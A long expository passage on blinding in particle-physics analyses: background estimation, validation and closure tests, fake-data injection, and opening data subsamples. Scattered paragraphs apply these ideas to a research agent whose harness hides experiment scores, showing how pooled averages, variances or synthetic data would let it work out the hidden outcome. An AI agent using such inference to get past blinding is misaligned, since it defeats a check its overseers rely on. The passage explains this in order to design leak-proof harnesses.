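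Sometimes the correlation is too strong for physicists to use the method. *First search for K⁺→π⁺νν̄ using the decay-in-flight technique* (2018) reports that NA62 could not use it for kaons that decay into two charged pions, a positron and a neutrino. The selection removes these decays by counting particles, and the number of particles that reach the detector is correlated with the missing mass. The collaboration estimated this background from simulation instead. For decays into a muon and a neutrino, where the correlation was weaker, it kept the method, measured the correlation's effect, and assigned the estimate a 30% uncertainty.

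### Testing the prediction before opening the box

A closure test checks a background method in a place where the true answer is known. The simplest place is a simulation, where the physicists can count the background in region A directly. The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Machine learning method for enforcing variable independence in background estimation*, defines the failure to close as

$$\left|1 - \frac{N_B N_C}{N_A N_D}\right|,$$

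which is 20% in the correlated example, where the method predicts 40 and the answer is 50. But a method that works on simulated events may fail on real ones. Physicists therefore also test it on real data in a validation region, between the control and signal regions.

Baak and colleagues describe the order of work. The physicists fit the background model to the control regions alone, use it to predict the counts in the validation regions, and compare those predictions with the data. Only when the two agree do they extend the prediction to the signal region and open it. They measure the agreement in each region with a number called the pull,

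$$\text{pull} = \frac{n_{\text{observed}} - n_{\text{predicted}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{predicted}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{statistical}}^2}},$$

where the first error in the denominator is the uncertainty of the prediction and the second is the expected fluctuation of the count. A correct model gives pulls that scatter around zero. If most of them are positive, the model underestimates the background.

NA62 publishes detailed results of these tests, which use regions between the signal regions and the areas dominated by each common decay. The collaboration calls them "control regions" but uses them for validation. *Observation of the K⁺→π⁺νν̄ decay and measurement of its branching ratio* gives results for seven of them. The p-value, which is the probability of a disagreement at least as large as the observed one if the predictions are correct, was 0.80 overall and 0.24 for the worst region. To test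 the stray-pion prediction, the physicists built ten more samples by loosening or reversing one requirement at a time, and the overall p-value was 0.97. The signal regions held 31 events, against 11.0 expected from background. For the 2023–2024 data, Chang reports p-values of 0.65 and 0.79 for the two sets of tests while the signal regions were still closed. After opening them, the collaboration counted 33 events, with 11.9 expected from background and about 23 from the K⁺→π⁺νν̄ decay at the Standard Model rate.

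A good p-value is reassuring only if the test could have detected a wrong prediction. *An investigation of the very rare K⁺→π⁺νν̄ decay* (2020), an earlier NA62 paper, reports two such regions for the decay into two pions, with 2.6 and 5.2 events expected and 2 and 5 observed. If the true background had been twice the prediction, the physicists would have seen seven or fewer events in total only about 1% of the time, so the test excludes an error of that size. *Searches for lepton number violating K⁺→π⁻(π⁰)e⁺e⁺ decays* (2022), which looked for a forbidden kaon decay, has a much weaker test, with 0.48 events expected in the control region and 1 observed. That result would be unsurprising even if the true background were three times the prediction. But the physicists expected only 0.044 background events in the signal region and found none, so even a threefold error would hardly matter.

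CMS had no suitable validation regions in a search for supersymmetric particles, so it built them inside the control regions. It took the part of the plane that fails one of the cuts, divided it into four smaller regions, and used three to predict the fourth. It then moved the boundaries towards the signal region in small steps and repeated the test, stopping when the simulated signal would make up 5% of the fourth region. Data and simulation agreed well, and the remaining differences led to an uncertainty of 3% to 15%, depending on the category of events. Like the signal-to-background thresholds for hiding bins, the 5% limit can allow a significant signal in a region with many events. In a region with 10,000 events, 5% is 500 events, or five standard deviations.

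### When a validation region fails

With ten validation regions, there is a 37% chance that at least one will be more than two sigma off even if the method is sound, so it makes sense to decide beforehand how much overall disagreement counts as a failure. If the test fails, the physicists may discover a background they had overlooked or a mistake in the method, and fix it. If they find neither, the CMS paper allows either a correction factor or an additional uncertainty.

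The choice between these can decide the result. Suppose the method predicts 400 events in a large validation region and 40 ± 4 in the signal region. The validation region holds 500 events, and the signal region, when it is later unblinded, holds 60.

| Response to the failed test | Prediction in the signal region | Significance of 60 events |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 40 | 2.7 sigma |
| Add a 20% uncertainty | 40 | 1.8 sigma |
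| Multiply by 500/400 | 50 | 1.2 sigma |

Like the choice of curve, all of this has to be settled before anyone looks at the data in the signal region. Once the physicists have adjusted the model until it agrees with a validation region, that agreement no longer tests the model, so they need another region that they didn't use for the adjustment.

A research agent can run a closure test too. In the comparison of two training methods, the agent could split the ten runs of the older method at random into two groups of five and apply its full analysis to them as if they came from different methods. Since the true difference is zero, the analysis is faulty if it regularly produces a significant difference. The agent can discover this without seeing any scores from the new method.

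### Backgrounds that appear only in the box

Neither sidebands nor control regions can reveal a background that is confined to the hidden region. If an unknown background process adds 20 events at the mass of the signal, the sidebands will still hold 400 events and the prediction will still be 100, but the physicists will find 120 events in the hidden region. The data outside that region would look the same if those 20 events were a real signal. A validation region does not help either, because it tests the prediction only for backgrounds that contribute events to it.

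A control sample can also miss part of the background it is supposed to represent. NA62's physicists noticed a significant excess in one of the two signal regions in their 2021–2022 data, compared with the 2016–2018 data. The cause was a decay into a muon, a neutrino and a photon. When the muon and the photon struck the same spot in the calorimeter, which measures particle energies, the software could misidentify them as a pion. The higher beam intensity made this error more common. The control sample for muon decays did not contain these events, so the usual estimate left them out.

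The physicists then studied the process in separate data and simulation, and found they could identify its events by including the photon in the missing-mass calculation. A new cut reduced this background by a factor of 20 and removed only 0.4% of the signal. They predicted that 0.82 ± 0.43 events would remain, and tested the method on neighbouring data. The cut was prompted by an excess in a signal region, which is a reason for caution in a blinded analysis. But it follows from a known process that the physicists measured elsewhere, and it removes so little signal that it could hardly have been used to steer the result.

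Klein and Roodman advise physicists to decide before unblinding whether they would apply a forgotten cut afterwards or keep the events it would remove and accept a weaker limit. If they apply the cut, they must work out how the whole procedure affects the statistics. If the events look like neither signal nor any known background, they may say so, but they may not adjust the cuts to include or reject individual events.

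### Signal in the control regions

If the signal exists, a little of it usually ends up in the control regions as well as the signal region. This contamination makes the background prediction too high and gives the analyst a glimpse of the signal.

Suppose 10 signal events fall in region B of the earlier example. B now holds 210 events, and the prediction for A rises from 40 to 210 × 300 / 1,500 = 42. The physicists would then subtract two events too many from A. If A contains 20 signal events, they would underestimate the signal by a tolerable 10%, but if it contains only 4, they would underestimate it by half.

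Kasieczka and colleagues derive the general rule. Let δ be the ratio of signal to background in a region. When the δ values in the control regions are small, the share of the signal that the method wrongly subtracts is

$$r = \frac{\delta_B + \delta_C - \delta_D}{\delta_A}.$$

Physicists had usually checked only that the contamination was small compared with the background in each control region. It also has to be small compared with δ_A, which is a much stricter condition when the signal region is mostly background. In the paper's example, A holds about 1,000 background events and the signal adds 10%. Background alone would produce such an excess with a probability of 0.0015. If the signal in B is just 4% of the background there, the reported probability rises to 0.03. At 6%, it is 0.1, which is consistent with an ordinary fluctuation. Adding a 5% uncertainty to cover the contamination raises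 the probability further, from 0.03 to 0.16 in the 4% case.

The error usually makes a real signal harder to find and does not create a false one. The exception is signal in D, which lowers the prediction, but events in D fail both cuts and the region usually contains the least signal.

The contamination in this example tells the analyst little about the signal. The background in B fluctuates by about √200 ≈ 14 events, so an analyst who looks only at the total cannot recognise 10 extra events. The risk of unblinding is greater if the analyst can plot B in another variable where the signal forms a narrow peak, or tunes cuts on B for a long time.

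After unblinding, physicists can correct for contamination by fitting all four regions together to estimate the amount of signal in each, as *Dark sector searches with the CMS experiment* describes. The fit needs the count in A, so until then they have to rely on simulated signals. *Background estimation in the search for single production of vector-like quarks* (2021), about a search at ATLAS, CERN's other large general-purpose LHC experiment, checks four simulated signals with different masses and interaction strengths and finds negligible signal in the control regions. This check protects the estimate against signals similar to the simulated ones.

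### Recovering the hidden count by subtraction

Contamination depends on where the signal falls. The other leak occurs when the total event count is released, because an analyst can subtract the sideband count to get the exact count in the hidden window. If there are 520 events in total and 400 in the sidebands, the window contains 120.

The leak is easy to overlook because analysis software routinely prints how many events remain after each cut, and each number seems harmless. Suppose a new cut reduces the total from 520 to 505 and the visible events from 400 to 390. The analyst can then calculate that the cut removed 5 of the 120 hidden events, or 4.2%, compared with 2.5% of the visible ones. Someone who repeats this for many candidate cuts and keeps those that spare the hidden events will create a false signal, just as the ten biased cuts did. Adding a fixed secret number to every total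 would not prevent this, because the number cancels when the analyst subtracts the total after the cut from the total before it.

The same subtraction works on averages. Take the two training methods again, with ten runs each, and suppose that the harness hides all scores from the new method. The agent may see the average of the older method, which is 70.0. A summary log also reports the average over all twenty runs, which is 71.5. Since the arms are equal in size, the new method's average must be 73.0. For arms of any size,

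$$\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}} = \frac{n_{\text{old}} + n_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{new}}}\left(\bar{x}_{\text{pooled}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}\right).$$

With ten runs in each arm, the difference is 2 × (71.5 − 70.0) = 3.0 points. The agent has therefore calculated the experiment's outcome from a log entry and data it had permission to see.

Measures of spread can reveal the size of the difference between the arms even if the averages are hidden. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point within each arm and 1.8 points across all twenty scores, the agent can calculate the gap between the arms' averages. For arms of equal size, the pooled variance is the variance within an arm plus the square of half the gap, so the gap is 2 × √(1.8² − 1²) ≈ 3 points. The agent cannot tell from this which method is better, but it may already strongly expect one of them to be.

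A pooled number is safe to show a blinded analyst as long as nobody releases the matching number for one arm. BaBar relied on this when it measured a difference between the decay times of B mesons and their antiparticles. Klein and Roodman explain that by its third published result, the collaboration plotted only the combined decay times of both kinds, in which the difference vanishes. The physicists could still check that their fit described the data. If they had also plotted the B mesons alone, anyone could have subtracted one plot from the other to get the antiparticles' decay times.

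A harness can prevent the simplest version of this leak by calculating every total and average only from data that the agent may see. Before it releases a number that pools visible and hidden data, it must check that number against everything it has already released, including sample sizes and the logs of earlier runs.

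## Developing the analysis on simulated and fabricated data

Analysts can plot, count and average simulated events as often as they like without such a check, provided that nobody used the hidden data to make the events. This makes simulation the safest thing to show a blinded analyst.

Barlow's *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes how physicists simulate events. They take the expected distributions of directions, energies and decay times from theory. A program draws particles at random from those distributions and sends them through a software model of the detector, where some collide with the beam pipe and others pass through gaps. The physicists process the resulting signals with the same programs they use on real data. Because they know which process produced each simulated event, they can count how many simulated signal events a cut keeps.

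### Choosing a cut by expected sensitivity

Some theories predict that a neutron inside an atomic nucleus can turn into an antineutron. The antineutron would annihilate with a neighbouring proton or neutron and produce three or four pions on average. In MicroBooNE's detector, a tank of liquid argon that records images of particle tracks, the pion tracks would form a star shape. Most of the background comes from cosmic-ray muons, which leave straight tracks.

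Abratenko, Alterkait and colleagues (2023), in *First application of a liquid argon time projection chamber*, searched for such stars in data the detector recorded while its neutrino beam was off. They simulated only the annihilations and overlaid them on real recordings of cosmic rays, so the noise and the background were real. Their full selection kept 1,147,157 of 1,633,525 simulated annihilations (70.2%) and 32 of 1,618,827 background events (0.0020%).

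One step of the selection required a minimum score from a neural network. For each candidate minimum, the physicists calculated the longest lifetime for this process that they could expect to rule out if no signal existed. A longer lifetime means a more sensitive search.

| Minimum score | Signal kept so far | Expected background | Expected limit (10²⁵ years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.797 | 82.7% | 24.8 | 2.62 |
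| 0.799 | 80.1% | 17.5 | 2.98 |
| 0.800 | 73.6% | 14.2 | 2.99 |
| 0.801 | 63.9% | 10.7 | 2.95 |
| 0.803 | 34.9% | 6.9 | 1.95 |

The physicists set this cut at 0.800. The sensitivity barely changes between 0.799 and 0.801, although the expected background falls from 17.5 to 10.7 events. This leaves room for a biased choice, which the physicists avoided by picking the value with the highest expected sensitivity, calculated without the final data. They chose the cuts in the other two steps by looking at plots, which was also safe because they had not yet opened the final data. The last of these cuts reduced the expected background from 14.2 events to 3.2.

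### The Asimov dataset

To find the expected sensitivity of an analysis, physicists can simulate thousands of experiments, each with its own random fluctuations, and take the median result. *Asymptotic formulae for likelihood-based tests of new physics* (Cowan, Cranmer and colleagues, 2010) justifies a shortcut that needs only one artificial dataset, called the Asimov dataset. Every count in it equals its expected value, even if that is a fraction such as 3.2 events. The name comes from Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, in which one representative voter replaces the whole electorate.

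For a single count with a known expected background b and an expected signal s, the median significance is approximately

$$Z = \sqrt{2\left[(s+b)\ln\left(1+\frac{s}{b}\right) - s\right]}.$$

With 100 background events and 20 signal events, Z is 1.94, close to the simpler estimate of 20/√100 = 2. The simpler estimate fails for small counts. With 1 background event and 5 signal events, it gives 5 sigma, but the formula gives 3.4.

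Physicists can extend the calculation to a whole histogram. *A Practical Guide to Sensitivity Projections for Beyond the Standard Model Physics* (2026) uses the Standard Model prediction as the Asimov dataset to estimate how strongly it would exclude a rival theory. If the two predictions differ only slightly in each bin, the square of the significance is close to Pearson's chi-squared, which is the squared difference in each bin divided by the rival's prediction, summed over the bins. If the Standard Model predicts 400 events in each of twenty bins and the rival predicts 410, the sum is 20 × 10²/410 ≈ 4.9, so the experiment could expect to exclude the rival at √4.9 ≈ 2.2 sigma.

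None of this requires real events from the signal region. But an Asimov dataset has no fluctuations, so it cannot show whether an analysis works on real, untidy data. Physicists test that with signal injection, in which someone adds a known amount of signal to a dataset and the analysts try to recover it.

### Recovering an unknown amount of signal

MicroBooNE's antineutron search included such a test. The collaboration divided its beam-off data at random into four samples. It used 40% to train the selection and 50% to measure the efficiency and the background, and it reserved 5% for the final result. It made fake data by injecting signal events into the remaining 5%. The analysts didn't know what fraction of the fake data was signal.

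Of the 158,681 events in the fake data, 268 passed the selection. If x is the fraction of signal, the expected number of passing events is

$$E = xN\epsilon_s + (1-x)N\epsilon_b,$$

where N is the total number of events, ε_s = 0.70 is the signal efficiency and ε_b = 0.0000197 is the background efficiency. Setting E equal to 268 and solving for x gives

$$x = \frac{268/158{,}681 - 0.0000197}{0.70 - 0.0000197} \approx 0.00238,$$

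or 0.24%. Abratenko and colleagues report 0.23% from their fit. The fit minimises (268 − E)²/E, which is zero when E is 268, so it should give the same answer as the formula. Rounding may explain the small difference.

The true fraction was 0.25%, or about 397 injected events. On average, 278 of them would pass, along with 3 background events, for a total of 281. The observed count of 268 is 13 lower, within the expected fluctuation of about 17. The paper reports an uncertainty of 0.03 percentage points on the fitted fraction, so the fit agrees with the true value.

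The test shows that the selection and the arithmetic work for a large signal, but it hardly checks the background estimate, which matters most when the signal is tiny or absent. If the true background had been 6.4 events instead of 3.2, the estimate of x would have moved by only 0.003 percentage points, a tenth of its uncertainty. The collaboration found 2 events in the final data, against 3.2 expected from background. A second fake dataset with no injected signal would have been a better rehearsal for that result.

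The test also could not show whether real annihilations look like the simulated ones. To estimate the error from any mismatch, the physicists repeated the simulation with other models of the nucleus, of collisions inside the argon and of the detector's response. These changes gave the efficiency a combined uncertainty of 8.6%, but that covers only the alternatives they tried.

### Five datasets with unknown alterations

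MicroBooNE's searches for electron neutrinos had to pass a broader test. An earlier experiment, MiniBooNE, had recorded a 4.8 sigma excess of events resembling electron neutrinos over the Standard Model prediction. Three MicroBooNE groups looked for the same excess, each with its own event selection.

Kamp (2023), in *Experimental and Phenomenological Investigations of the MiniBooNE Anomaly*, describes tests that the collaboration required before any group could open its signal data. Each group received five simulated datasets that differed from the standard simulation in ways the group didn't know. The alterations included a large injected excess and changes to the models of how neutrinos interact with nuclei. The groups ran their full statistical analysis on every dataset, and their conclusions were always consistent with what the datasets contained. *Search for an anomalous excess of charged-current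 νₑ interactions without pions*, which reports one of the three searches, adds that the group had already frozen its selection and that some of its fake datasets had no injected signal. Datasets without a signal can reveal an analysis that finds an excess whether or not one is present.

The precision of each analysis determined how demanding its tests were. Kamp's group measured the excess as a multiple of the one MiniBooNE saw, so 0 means no excess and 1 means an excess equal to MiniBooNE's. With an Asimov dataset at strength 1, the expected one-sigma range was 0.53 to 1.66. A single fake dataset could therefore have revealed that an analysis missed a large signal entirely, but not that it recovered 20% too little signal.

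The group also used an Asimov dataset with no excess and found that it could expect to exclude strengths above 0.75 at 90% confidence. The real data excluded strengths above 0.25. *Search for an anomalous excess of charged-current quasi-elastic νₑ interactions* (Abratenko, An and colleagues, 2021) reports 25 selected events against a prediction of 29.0. Kamp explains that the shortfall at low energies, where the excess should have appeared, made the limit stronger than expected. Without the expected limit for comparison, a reader might credit the limit's strength entirely to the quality of the experiment.

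A research agent can also inject a signal. In its closure test on the older training method, it can add 3 points to every score in one of the two groups of five runs. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, its analysis should then report a difference of about 3 points, with a standard error of √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.63. Suppose the agent had decided to discard any score more than 2 points from the older method's average of 70, assuming that such runs must be faulty. With no added difference, this rule removes about 5% of the runs in each group, and the closure test reveals no problem. After the injection, it removes about 84% of the improved runs, which shows the agent that its rule would erase a real improvement.

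### What the simulation leaves out

A simulation contains only the effects that its developers put in. If they don't know that a faulty cable produces false events, neither the simulation nor a fake dataset made from it will contain those events. Klein and Roodman say that physicists rarely trust a simulation enough to develop an entire analysis on it. One kind of blinding adds false signal events to real data, and they say that simulated events are often not realistic enough for this. For that reason, the neutrino experiment SNO added real neutrons instead.

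Small errors in a simulation can matter as much as missing effects. KTeV, an experiment at Fermilab, compared the rates of four kaon decays to measure a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter. Its simulation was used to correct a ratio of event counts by about 10%. The final ratio of rates differs from 1 by six times the asymmetry, so an error of 0.001 in that ratio shifts the asymmetry by about 0.00017, which is comparable to the total uncertainty of 0.0001 to 0.0002 that KTeV was aiming for. The collaboration therefore had to compare its simulation with real data extensively, which it could do without calculating the asymmetry.

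MicroBooNE physicists made similar checks with particles they already understood. Muons that stop in the detector decay into low-energy electrons, and neutral pions decay into photons that can look like electrons. They compared the rates of both kinds of event in data and simulation, and used the events to calibrate the energy scale. The good agreement suggested that the software could find electrons at the low energies where the excess would appear.

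Fake-data tests don't cover everything. The analysis by Kamp's group passed all five of them, but when the group opened its signal data, even the prediction with no excess fitted poorly, with a p-value of 0.014. Kamp thinks a surplus of events between 800 and 900 MeV was a fluctuation, but the shortfall at low energies may have been real, because all three searches saw something similar.

MicroBooNE physicists also checked whether their validation test would catch a simulation that was wrong enough to distort the result. They used fake data from NuWro, a program that simulates neutrino interactions differently from their usual one, GENIE. *Search for an Anomalous Excess of Single Photons* (2025) describes two versions of this check. When the physicists left out the uncertainties on the neutrino beam and the detector, the simulation failed validation, and the measured interaction rate would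 have been biased. When they included all uncertainties, the simulation passed and the measured rate was unbiased. *Data-driven model validation for neutrino-nucleus cross section measurements* (2024) reports that in every NuWro study the validation test showed at least as much disagreement as the final measurement did. This is good evidence that the test can catch harmful errors, at least errors about the size of the differences between NuWro and GENIE.

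### When a simulation leaks

A simulation stops being safe when someone adjusts it to the hidden data. The earlier search had 400 events in its sidebands and 120 in a hidden window a quarter as wide. If someone scales a simulation of flat background until its total matches the real total of 520, it will have 416 events in the sidebands and 104 in the window. An analyst who knows how the scaling works can add the two simulated counts to get 520, then subtract the 400 visible events to find the 120 hidden ones. The scaling also biases the result, because the signal raises the background prediction in the window from 100 events to 104, which shrinks the excess from 20 to 16. An Asimov dataset built from this simulation would have both faults. The physicists can avoid them by scaling the simulation to the sidebands alone.

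If the simulation assumes a previously published value of the quantity being measured, analysts who adjust their corrections until data and simulation agree pull the new result towards the old one. They also learn roughly what the new result is if they compare data with simulation in the variable that determines it, because good agreement means that the old value was about right.

Physicists can test for this pull with fake data that contradict the simulation. *Measurements of the electron neutrino-argon differential cross section without pions* (2026) describes a MicroBooNE analysis developed with the GENIE simulation. The physicists tested it on fake data from NuWro, then on versions of one NuWro distribution with 15% more and 15% fewer events. Each time, the measured result was closer to the fake data than to GENIE. An earlier MicroBooNE paper, *First double-differential measurement of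 kinematic imbalance in neutrino interactions* (2023), describes tests on two other fake datasets, one made without the collaboration's usual adjustments to GENIE and one with twice as many interactions of one type. The analysis recovered the true values within the expected uncertainty.

A blinded analysis can legitimately use an earlier result that defines its question. MicroBooNE based its simulated excess on MiniBooNE's measurement because the goal was to find out whether that particular excess would reappear. The analysts learned where to look from that measurement without learning what their own hidden data contained.

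### Dummy data and synthetic data

Researchers in other fields often have no theory they can use to simulate their data. They can still write and test their code on dummy data, which have the same columns as the real data but invented values.

OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on patient records held by doctors' practices in England, is designed so that researchers write their analysis code on dummy data and then submit it to run on the real records. They first write a query that defines the patients and variables they need. According to OpenSAFELY's *How to use dummy data in an ehrQL dataset definition*, the same command produces a dummy dataset on a researcher's own computer and the real one inside the secure environment. To make the dummy dataset, the software generates tables that fit the query and then runs the query on them. Researchers can also supply their own dummy data, with rules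 that make the values plausible, such as requiring every medical event to fall between a patient's birth and death.

OpenSAFELY has researchers develop their code on dummy data mainly to protect privacy, but the Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group that develops it, says the design also encourages researchers to start from a hypothesis and discourages changes midway. The design doesn't enforce blinding, because researchers can still explore the real data by submitting code. Researchers also can't learn from dummy data what is wrong with the real records. The Bennett Institute's *Messy data to meaningful insights* (2026) recommends planning cleaning rules, such as an upper age limit, before seeing the real data, but says this isn't always possible.

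OpenSAFELY's *What is dummy data?* states that dummy data are not a faithful recreation of the real data. This is an advantage for a blinded analyst. Some synthetic data are designed to be faithful, and are drawn from a statistical model fitted to the real records. No row belongs to a real person, but the synthetic data reproduce the averages and relationships in the real data, which may include the outcome the analyst is not supposed to see.

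Suppose the harness fits a model to the ten runs of each training method, which average 70.0 and 73.0 points with a standard deviation of 1, and then gives the agent 1,000 synthetic runs of each method. The synthetic averages will differ by 3.0 points, give or take 0.04, so the agent will learn the outcome almost exactly without seeing any real scores. Fitting each column separately would remove the link between method and score, but the agent could still infer the size of the gap from the spread of the pooled scores. Fitting the model only to the older method's runs would be safe if the agent is already allowed to see those runs.

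People may call either kind of dataset synthetic, so the two have to be told apart by which data went into making them. OpenSAFELY's generator can run on a laptop that holds no patient records, so it cannot copy anything from them. A person could still carry over information from the records by setting the dummy values to match results they had already seen. In an earlier version of the workflow, OpenSAFELY asked researchers to specify the distributions they expected, which is harmless only if those expectations come from a source other than the patient records.

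If the generator has access to the real data, the harness can test whether the hidden scores affect its output. It runs the generator once on the real data and once on a copy with altered hidden scores, using the same random seed so that randomness can't cause a difference. If the outputs differ, the hidden scores have influenced the synthetic data, and the agent should not see that data before commitment. If the outputs are identical, the harness should repeat the test with other changes, because a large change may affect the output even when a small one does not.

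## Opening a small part of the real data

The hidden events may contain faults that appear in neither the sidebands nor the simulation, such as the clusters of spurious events in CDMSlite's signal region. To find them early, physicists sometimes open a small random part of the real data, including the signal region, and keep the rest closed. They develop the analysis on this prescaled subsample, then freeze the analysis and apply it to the remaining data.

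Physicists once overlooked a rare pion decay while they concentrated on suppressing background, though one look at the data could have revealed it. Klein and Roodman credit the story to the physicist Burt Richter. Most pions decay into a muon, which lives for about two microseconds before it produces a positron. In the rare decay that Richter wanted, the positron appears promptly. When he heard that an experiment at CERN had seen this decay at a rate of around one in ten thousand, he switched from the delayed events to the prompt ones and saw the signal. An experiment able to detect a single decay at the earlier limit of one in a million would have collected about 100 at the CERN rate, including about 10 in a tenth of its data.

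A subsample also helps when a hidden box is impossible. Klein and Roodman say that dividing the data is the only method they review that is readily usable in a search for a particle of unknown mass.

### When a slice can represent the whole

A cut that enlarges a peak by chance in a small slice of the data will barely enlarge it in a much larger dataset. Klein and Roodman write that the slice must be chosen without bias, resemble the rest of the data, and be large enough to show the backgrounds but too small to bias the full result.

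Physicists can easily choose the slice without bias by using a random number generator. The choice becomes biased when they base it on something in the data, for example by opening only the periods when the detector was recording events at a high rate. The slice must also stay the same. If the software draws a new random tenth each time it runs, an analyst who runs it ten times will have seen about 65% of the data.

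The slice often differs from the rest of the data because conditions change, as when parts of a detector go offline or the beam's intensity varies. Klein and Roodman advise sampling more often than the known conditions change. SENSEI, a dark matter search at the SNOLAB underground laboratory in Canada, illustrates the danger, although it used separate commissioning data instead of a random slice. *SENSEI at SNOLAB* (2024) reports that the physicists chose their selection on the commissioning data and applied it to the hidden data. They found more single-electron events in the commissioning data taken after each hidden period than in the data taken before it, which suggested that a malfunctioning cooler might also have raised the rate towards the end of the hidden periods. The commissioning data taken before the hidden periods would not have revealed this on its own.

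Klein and Roodman concede that the size requirement is, strictly speaking, almost never met. If a tenth of the data contains no background events, the expected number in that tenth could still be as high as 2.3 at 90% confidence, so the expected number in the whole dataset could be as high as 23. If the slice with no background events is only 0.5% of the data, the limit for the whole dataset rises to 460. They recommend taking the smallest slice that meets the other two requirements and then deciding whether the resulting limit on the background is acceptable.

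*Upper limits from the LIGO and TAMA detectors* describes a search for bursts of gravitational waves in which physicists did their preliminary tuning on a tenth of the data. That tenth had too few background events to set one last threshold, so they used simulations and the full data with the detectors' records shifted in time, which made any coincidence between detectors accidental.

### What a slice reveals about the full result

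Suppose an analyst opens a fraction f of the data, and the events are independent of one another. Let z be the size of the measured effect in standard deviations, calculated separately for the slice, the rest and the full dataset. For a simple average, or an excess over a large known background, the three are related by

$$z_{\text{full}} = \sqrt{f}\,z_{\text{slice}} + \sqrt{1-f}\,z_{\text{rest}}.$$

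The slice and the rest of the data fluctuate independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation between the slice and the full result is √f, where f is the fraction of the data in the slice. For a tenth of the data, the correlation is 0.32.

If the full data contain a real 5 sigma effect, the slice will show it at 5 × 0.32 ≈ 1.6 sigma on average. That is too weak to claim a discovery, but the effect will have the right sign in the slice 94% of the time. The sign matters if an analyst, human or software, only wants to know which of two methods is better.

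Suppose there is no real effect and the slice fluctuates upwards by 2 sigma. The rest of the data will average zero, so the expected full result is 0.32 × 2 ≈ 0.6 sigma if the physicists keep the slice and zero if they discard it. Discarding it also shrinks the dataset, which reduces a real 5 sigma effect to 4.7 sigma.

| Fraction opened | Correlation with full result | 5 sigma effect, as seen in the slice | Expected full result after a 2 sigma fluctuation, slice kept | 5 sigma effect, slice discarded |
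|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| 70% | 0.84 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The fluctuation behind the 0.6 sigma shift would be in the data whether or not anyone had looked, so it becomes a bias only when analysts tune their cuts to enlarge it. In the earlier example, ten slightly biased cuts produced a false signal of 3.1 sigma. If analysts tuned their cuts this way on a 10% slice and kept the slice in the final analysis, the full result would be about 1.0 sigma too high, or 1.7 sigma with a 30% slice.

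Discarding the slice removes this error, but the analysts still know what they saw in it. If they saw a promising 1.6 sigma excess, they may prefer the background curve that predicts fewer events in the rest of the data, and that choice would bias the final result. Klein and Roodman say that a subsample by itself prevents only statistical bias, which is the tuning of cuts to enhance fluctuations.

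The formula also fails when the whole signal may be one or two events. If the data contain a single true decay, a tenth of the data has a 10% chance of including it. If it did, the analysts would know the outcome before finishing the method.

### Sampling whole blocks of time

Events aren't always independent. Suppose a faulty amplifier produces about 20 bursts of noise during an experiment, each with 50 events. If physicists open a random tenth of the individual events, they will see about 5 from every burst, and they can estimate the number of noise events in the full data by multiplying their count by ten. If the number of bursts varies at random from one experiment to the next, the correlation between the count in the slice and the full count is 0.92, far above the 0.32 that the formula for independent events gives. The closed data are then no longer a fresh test, because the physicists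 have tuned their cuts on part of every burst.

They can avoid this by opening a tenth of the running time, in blocks longer than a burst. They will then see about two complete bursts and no part of the others, and the correlation returns to 0.32. However, two bursts give only a rough idea of how common the fault is. Klein and Roodman recommend blocks especially for experiments without an accelerator, where correlations in time are more often important.

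LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, used a fixed timetable for its early searches. *Searching for gravitational waves emitted by binaries with spinning components* (2010) gives the rule for the open data, which the collaboration called the playground. Each block lasts 600 seconds and starts at

$$t_n = 729273613 + 6370\,n,$$

where n is any whole number and the first term is the start of LIGO's second science run, in seconds of GPS time. The playground is therefore 600/6370, or 9.4%, of any long stretch of data. As *Searching for Gravitational Waves from Binary Inspirals with LIGO* (2007) explains, the regular spacing makes the playground representative of the entire run. A day contains about 13.6 of these intervals, so the blocks fall at different hours on successive days. Nobody can redraw the slice, because the timetable determines it permanently.

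SuperCDMS used shorter intervals in a recent search for dark matter with a silicon detector weighing about a gram. *Search for low-mass electron-recoil dark matter* (Albakry, Alkhatib and colleagues, 2025) reports that analysts could see the first three of every ten consecutive data files. Each file covered five minutes, so they saw 15 minutes out of every 50. This pattern samples any change that takes several hours, but it could miss a fault that recurs every 50 minutes, because the fault might always fall in the closed files. Choosing the files at random within each group of ten would reduce that risk.

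### How much experiments have opened

Experiments have chosen fractions ranging from less than 1% to most of the data. Klein and Roodman list several, and more recent papers report others.

| Experiment | Part opened early | How the physicists used it |
|---|---|---|
| MiniBooNE | 0.5% of all data | Alongside a hidden box |
| LIGO | About 10%, in time blocks | For tuning; left out of upper limits |
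| IceCube | 10% | For tuning; discarded |
| E888 | 10% of the data inside the box | Alongside the hidden box |
| MicroBooNE, single-photon search | 10% | To validate the analysis |
| NOMAD | First run, 20% of the data | Openly, before a blind analysis of later data |
| SuperCDMS | 30%, in time blocks | For tuning; discarded |
| E787 | One third of the events outside the box | To develop the background analysis |
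| SNO, first publication | 70% | To develop the analysis, with 30% held back as a check |

MiniBooNE could open so little of its data because its physicists were also free to inspect low-level properties of all the events, such as the behaviour of individual electronic channels. These properties carry no information about the physics result. Klein and Roodman make an exception for open-ended searches for unusual events, because someone who notices a few odd events on a monitor is likely to design an analysis that keeps them.

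E787, which searched for the same rare kaon decay as NA62, used its slice to prevent a different error. It developed its background analysis on one third of the events outside the box and measured the final background on the other two thirds. Physicists who tune cuts on a sample of background tend to remove the particular events in that sample, so the number left underestimates the true background. Suppose one third of the background sample holds 10 events and the physicists adjust the cuts until none remain. The other two thirds hold 20 events, of which the same cuts might leave 3. The background estimate should come from those 3, because the cuts were not tuned on that part of the sample.

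SNO, a solar neutrino experiment, reversed the usual proportions by developing its first analysis on 70% of the data. It used the remaining 30% to test for gross statistical bias. The test could not reliably detect smaller biases. If tuning had created a false 3 sigma effect in the open 70%, the two parts would have differed by only about 1.6 sigma on average.

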